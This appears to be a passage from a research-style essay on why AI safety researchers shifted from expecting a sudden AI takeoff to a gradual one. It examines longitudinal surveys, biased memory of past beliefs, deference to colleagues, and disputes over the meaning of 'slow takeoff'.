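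One participant in the same debate, apparently Filan, sensed that much of the shift came from different people writing about AI risk rather than from people changing their minds. Filan's own view of takeoff seems to have moved, so he presumably didn't mean that nobody had changed their mind. Another participant replied that a change in who was writing still counted against the old arguments, because newcomers would have repeated them if they had found them convincing.

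This reply has some merit. If newcomers read both sides and most of them sided with Christiano, their judgement counts as much as that of a researcher who switched, and perhaps more, since they had no earlier position to defend. But it counts for very little if they joined because they already disagreed with MIRI, or if they read only one side. Another participant pointed out that writing about a newly discovered problem doesn't mean rejecting the old ones.

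### Surveys that ask about the same people

The clearest way to distinguish researchers changing their minds from new people arriving with different views is to ask the same people the same question twice. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this with machine-learning researchers in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but they asked when AI would reach human level, not how sudden the takeoff would be. They knew of no earlier survey on AI progress that had gone back to the same respondents, so probably nobody had done so for takeoff speed by mid-2022.

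In 2019, researchers contacted all 352 people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 gave answers that the researchers could match to their earlier ones. In 2016, the combined forecast of these 49 gave a 50% chance that by 2062 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By 2019, the date had moved to 2076.

The overall forecast moved by only two years, from 2058 for the whole 2016 sample to 2060 for a newly contacted sample in 2019. But taken at face value, the results show that people who answered twice pushed their forecast back by 14 years. A stable or falling average therefore doesn't show whether individual researchers changed their minds.

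There are good reasons not to take the 14-year difference at face value. With only 49 people, it wasn't statistically significant, and the new sample got a slightly easier definition of human-level AI. The result also depended on the question format. Respondents who gave a probability for each of several fixed dates did seem to change their answers, while those who gave a date for each of several fixed probabilities didn't.

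The same survey asked about narrower achievements, such as writing a bestselling novel. The new sample expected 13 of 18 achievements to come sooner than the 2016 sample had. But among the people who answered both surveys, those who gave dates for fixed probabilities expected the achievements later than they had before. This comparison is also imperfect, because the 2016 survey asked when each achievement would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when somebody would accomplish it and make it public. That change alone could push the dates back. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about inferring how individuals changed their minds from a change in the average.

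#### The survey of safety researchers

The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* covered the relevant group, people working on AI safety and governance, but only once. Researchers contacted 135 of them in August 2020, and 75 responded. Of the respondents, 69% reported that they had lowered their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. In this scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.

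If all 75 answered that question, about 52 people had lowered their estimates. Even if none of the 60 people who didn't respond had lowered theirs, that would be 39% of everyone contacted. This is the best evidence against the view that only a few unusual individuals changed their minds. The survey also measured change from each person's first year, so it includes people like Garfinkel, whose changes of mind might otherwise be mistaken for the arrival of new people.

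But the survey doesn't show how far they moved. A researcher who went from 15% to 12% counts the same as one who went from 60% to 5%, so Daniel could still be right that few people had changed their minds "in major ways". The published results also don't separate respondents who raised their estimates from those who kept them unchanged. The survey relied on memory, and it reached only people still in the field, so it can't show what people who had left thought.

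The scenario also combines several claims, only one of which is about speed. In the main part of the survey, respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among the ways it might have happened. If they thought about their earlier views in the same way, they could have lowered their figure for this scenario just because they had learned about other dangers. Suppose a researcher once gave a 5% chance to a catastrophe of the "Superintelligence" kind and 1% to all other kinds of AI catastrophe combined. That scenario would account for 83% of the total risk. If the researcher later raised the other kinds to 15%, its share would fall to 25%, even though the researcher still gave it a 5% chance.

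Respondents could easily have come to see other catastrophes as more likely without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible, because almost all the other scenarios in the survey had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The researchers who ran the survey warned of this themselves. Respondents may also have come to doubt that an AI would be hostile, or that a single system would dominate.

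## How reliable are researchers' own accounts of why they changed?

Researchers' accounts of changing their minds are probably more reliable about which way they moved than about how far or why. People misremember their old opinions and often can't tell what influenced them. It's also unclear whether the shift towards gradual takeoff began before the best-known arguments for it appeared, and whether everyone who changed their view meant the same thing by "slow".

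### Remembering an old opinion

Garfinkel described what the people around him used to believe, then said he was "a bit fuzzy" about his own former views but guessed they had been similar. He seems to have inferred his old opinion partly from his memory of other people's, and he warned that this memory might be exaggerated too.

Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, measured how well people remember an opinion they have since changed. Students rated from 1 to 9 how much they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Seven to eleven weeks later, 128 students who had taken a clear side read a text that argued for only one side, then rated their belief again and tried to recall their first rating. A second experiment with 117 students used a similar method.

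These are the average ratings of the students whose text contradicted them, on a scale where 1 is complete confidence in their original side and 5 is unsure:

| | First answer | Answer after reading | First answer as they recalled it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second experiment | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

In the first experiment, the students' opinions moved by 1.79 points, but they remembered a change of only 0.44, about a quarter of the real one. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their old opinion, so careful readers may be just as prone to underestimating how much their views changed.

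If Garfinkel made the same mistake, his estimate of the risk from AI accidents fell by more than the factor of ten he reported. But memory can also exaggerate a change. Wolfe and Williams describe a theory from the psychologist Michael Ross, in which people recall a past opinion by starting from their present one and adjusting it according to whether they assume they have changed. Someone who thinks they have outgrown a belief may remember holding it more firmly than they did. This could easily happen on LessWrong, where users tend to admire people who change their minds.

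The same people can make both errors. In *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* (2026), Boeltzig, Schubotz and colleagues asked 243 American voters for predictions shortly before the 2024 presidential election and later asked them to recall those predictions. Harris voters remembered predicting a less fair election than they had, which brought the remembered forecast closer to their present opinion. But they also remembered being more optimistic than they had been, which made their disappointment look larger.

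The students are an imperfect comparison for AI safety researchers. Most of them probably had no children and knew little about the research on spanking, and some may have made up their first answer on the spot. Garfinkel, by contrast, became interested in AI through the classic arguments. People whose opinion helped determine their career will probably remember which side they were on, though perhaps not the probability they would have given.

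Remembering the cause of a change is a separate problem. In a 1977 study, two psychologists asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the psychologists asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

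*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that this doesn't show people are bad at introspection, because introspection gives access to the process of deciding, not to what caused the decision. That may be right, but it doesn't help much here, because "Christiano's essay changed my mind" is a claim about a cause.

A better defence of these accounts is that people read an essay on takeoff in order to judge its arguments, whereas shoppers don't normally think about where a pair of stockings is lying on a table. The reader who named the section on chimpanzees when replying to Christiano was probably right that it had an effect, but would have found it harder to tell how much Christiano's reputation had contributed.

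### Did the shift come before the essays?

Max Daniel disputed Garfinkel's account of the shift in a 2020 exchange with him. He recalled that by the summer of 2017 there was already a lot of talk, some of it from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". This was at least six months before Christiano and AI Impacts published their arguments. He also pointed to a post from summer 2017 in which Daniel Dewey set out his reservations about some of MIRI's research. Max Daniel remembered, too, an event on AI strategy in late 2017 or early 2018 where rapid takeoff didn't seem a particularly common view.

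If he was right, the essays can't have caused the shift among those people. But he was recalling other people's opinions from three years earlier, and their new "model of AI risk" could have differed from the old one in many ways besides takeoff speed. Dewey's post was written at the time, but it was about MIRI's research, and people could doubt that research while still expecting a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

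In February 2018, though, Christiano and Grace both still thought they disagreed with many people in the field. The most likely explanation is that views had begun to change in some organisations by 2017 but had changed much less elsewhere.

Garfinkel remarked that Christiano could have written his essay in the mid-2000s. If so, it is unclear why its arguments persuaded people only around 2018. Garfinkel considered whether new evidence had changed their minds. Some people had become more optimistic because modern AI learns from data, unlike the older kind, which programmers wrote by hand. But he noted that machine learning had largely overtaken the older approach by the time *Superintelligence* came out. He also thought there was little new evidence that AGI was far off, except that nobody had built it yet. In the end, he said he was still confused.

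An argument can go unheard for years even when somebody could have written it. A LessWrong user writing about the debate in 2020 suggested why the reply about chimpanzees might have come so late. Believers in AI risk had often argued with critics who denied that general intelligence was a meaningful idea or that it made anyone powerful. They defended the idea by comparing humans with other animals, and may have slipped into assuming that evolution had been selecting for general intelligence all along. This is a guess, but it would explain how people could think about the chimpanzee comparison for years and miss a fairly simple point.

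Some people had already noticed the problems with the classic arguments. One of them objected to a slide of Garfinkel's that seemed to imply nobody had, and linked to four of their own earlier posts and comments on LessWrong. Garfinkel replied that he hadn't meant to imply this. So when a researcher says that new arguments changed their mind, others may have already made those arguments.

Private conversations could explain part of the gap between 2017 and 2018. Garfinkel's ideas spread this way, since a colleague's essay credited them to him over a year before his interview came out. Max Daniel suspected something similar of Christiano, who, for all Daniel knew, had always held the concerns he later explained in public. There seems to be no public record of a draft of *Takeoff speeds* circulating in 2017, so this is only a possibility. If it happened, a researcher who credits the essay could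 correctly identify the argument but be wrong about when they first heard it.

Christiano's essay also made it easier for people to say what they already believed. Before it appeared in February 2018, anyone who doubted a sudden jump had to make much of the case themselves, but afterwards they could link to it. Someone who had long had doubts but first voiced them after it appeared could easily look like a convert.

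However, two people who replied to *Arguments about fast takeoff* said it had shifted their views in opposite directions, so the arguments did more than record an existing consensus.

### A new forecast or a new meaning of "slow"?

Some people who came to accept "slow takeoff" may have accepted only Christiano's meaning of the phrase, without changing any of their forecasts. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon complained that the word had caused people on LessWrong to waste a lot of time arguing past each other. One commenter agreed that the terms were confusing, then discovered that they also understood "faster takeoff" differently from Raemon, because they took "fast" to describe the slope of the curve.

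The LessWrong user who offered the explanation about chimpanzees also argued that people had only become less confident in one of the field's basic assumptions, rather than replacing them. MacAskill had made the shift sound broader when he said in a podcast that many of the most prominent people no longer made Bostrom's arguments.

The argument starts from the old claim that an AI better than humans at every relevant skill could improve itself very quickly. Existing AI had nothing like this ability, so progress would have to speed up somewhere in between. The acceleration could be gradual, so expecting a jump also requires believing in Yudkowsky's threshold for self-improvement.

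A researcher can give up the threshold without changing any other view. Christiano, for example, told 80,000 Hours that AI safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would probably have exploded by the time anyone built human-level AI. They disagreed mainly about what would happen before then. After reading the 2020 argument, one person said they had underestimated how much the old and new positions had in common. That person had changed their mind about the debate, but not necessarily about AI.

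The argument shows that "I stopped believing in fast takeoff" can describe quite a small revision to a theory, though even a small revision can matter a lot in practice. Shah agreed that the dispute was mostly about the path to powerful AI, but thought the path was important. Another commenter said that jumps determine which safety research will work. For instance, using older AI systems to supervise newer ones would probably fail after a large jump.

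One commenter doubted that anybody could say whether progress had been continuous, even in hindsight, because humanity goes from pointed sticks to superintelligence almost instantly when seen from far enough away, while every physical process looks smooth close up. The original writer replied that people could check whether AI systems below some level had failed to keep improving themselves. That would be a real test of the threshold, but neither Christiano nor AI Impacts used it, and people who say they moved towards "continuous" takeoff seldom specify which test they mean.

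More recent disputes are about what each side originally claimed. In one LessWrong exchange, apparently from late 2024, a user wrote that the world was clearly different from what most people had imagined in 2010, because AI would already be important by the time it could improve itself. Another user replied that believers in fast takeoff had never said earlier systems would be useless. According to this user, they had claimed that self-improvement could be very rapid once it needed little human involvement, a stage no AI had yet reached. The first user thought Yudkowsky must at least have pictured weaker systems mattering less, or he and Christiano wouldn't have misunderstood each other so often.

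In a later exchange, one user thought that takeoff had begun in a form people hadn't modelled, with AI becoming very strong at some tasks before it was fully general. Another answered that if takeoff had begun, or was only a couple of years away, it was the kind Christiano would call fast, because AI hadn't transformed the economy first. People could therefore see the same events as support for the gradualists or, by Christiano's own definition, as evidence against them.

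Someone who now believes that "fast takeoff" meant AI would be useless until the final moment may remember their old view as more extreme than it was, and so overstate how much their view has changed.

Accounts of what somebody expected to happen are much less vulnerable to this problem. A new definition of "slow" can't explain why Shlegeris came to expect turmoil before AGI, or why Garfinkel came to doubt the "brain in a box" scenario.

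### Who speaks up and what they leave out

Max Daniel said his views on AI risk hadn't changed significantly since 2016. He wrote this because Garfinkel had asked whether others shared his impression of a shift. Without that question, there would probably be no public record that Daniel's views had stayed the same.

Published accounts can make dramatic changes of mind look more common than they are, because researchers whose views stayed much the same are less likely to write about them. Suppose 10 out of 100 researchers change their minds dramatically and five of them write about it, while only three of the other 90 mention that their views are much the same. Five of the eight accounts, or 63%, would then describe a dramatic change, although only 10% of the researchers had one. The remedy is to ask everybody, including those with no story worth posting, as the 2020 survey of safety and governance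 researchers tried to do.

People may also leave out the influence of colleagues they respect. Max Daniel recalled that in 2016 and 2017, some people around him spent a long time interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand from a supposed authority. They once worried that "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, although it was unclear who these people were or how soon they meant. He thought the participants, himself included, would usually have done better to take an online course in machine learning.

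If researchers came to believe in a sudden jump by deferring to colleagues they respected, some could have dropped the belief the same way once those colleagues did, though hardly any say so. One of the plainest admissions of deference came from the participant in the 2019 discussion of MIRI's silence who hesitated to accept continuous takeoff because many people still expected a fast one.

*Accounting for error*, a sociological study based on interviews, reports a similar pattern among biochemists, who put a lot of effort into explaining why particular scientists had adopted correct or incorrect theories. They treated correct beliefs as the natural result of experimental evidence and blamed errors on influences from outside science. A researcher who has changed sides has a motive to explain their own past in the same way, attributing the old view to social pressure and the new one to good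 arguments.

Garfinkel's account partly fits this pattern. He blamed the old views partly on deference and associated the later scepticism with better criticism. But he doubted that a rational response to evidence could explain the whole shift, and said that the newer views, including his own, might be the mistaken ones.

Researchers who defer to others don't add independent evidence, so they shouldn't be counted as separate cases. Suppose each researcher who examines the arguments is twice as likely to favour gradual takeoff if it is coming than if it isn't. If five researchers examine the arguments separately and all favour it, the odds of gradual takeoff rise by a factor of 2⁵, or 32. If one examines them and the other four follow, the odds only double.

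Still, people can defer to someone and also be persuaded by their arguments. People decide whom to trust partly by reading what they write, and it makes sense to give more weight to someone with relevant expertise. A researcher who credits Christiano's essay may have been influenced by both its reasoning and Christiano's reputation, and nobody could now tell how much each contributed.

### What makes an account stronger

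The best check on a researcher's account is a dated statement of the earlier view. For example, Raemon commented in 2018 that "slow takeoff" used to suggest that ordinary institutions would cope, while the 2024 recollection includes only a longer wait. Neither Garfinkel nor Shlegeris has pointed to anything he wrote while he still expected a sudden jump.

Naming an argument also helps, because readers can check when it became public and whether it could justify the change. "I found Christiano convincing" gives them much less to check than the comment about chimpanzees.

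An account is also more useful if it says how much the researcher's view changed, preferably as a probability of a specific event. Ngo said his update was small, so he can't be counted as a convert to sudden takeoff. Christiano went further with the olympiad bet by writing down, before he knew the result, how much losing might change his view.

A change of mind is easier to believe if it affects what somebody does. Max Daniel's example was Karnofsky, who announced in September 2016 that he had come to take AI risk more seriously. His foundation then did the same. That revision wasn't about takeoff speed, but few people would doubt that it was real. The 2019 participant already mostly assumed a continuous takeoff in their work. Garfinkel's case is harder to judge by this standard, because he kept working on AI after losing confidence in the argument that had first drawn him to it.
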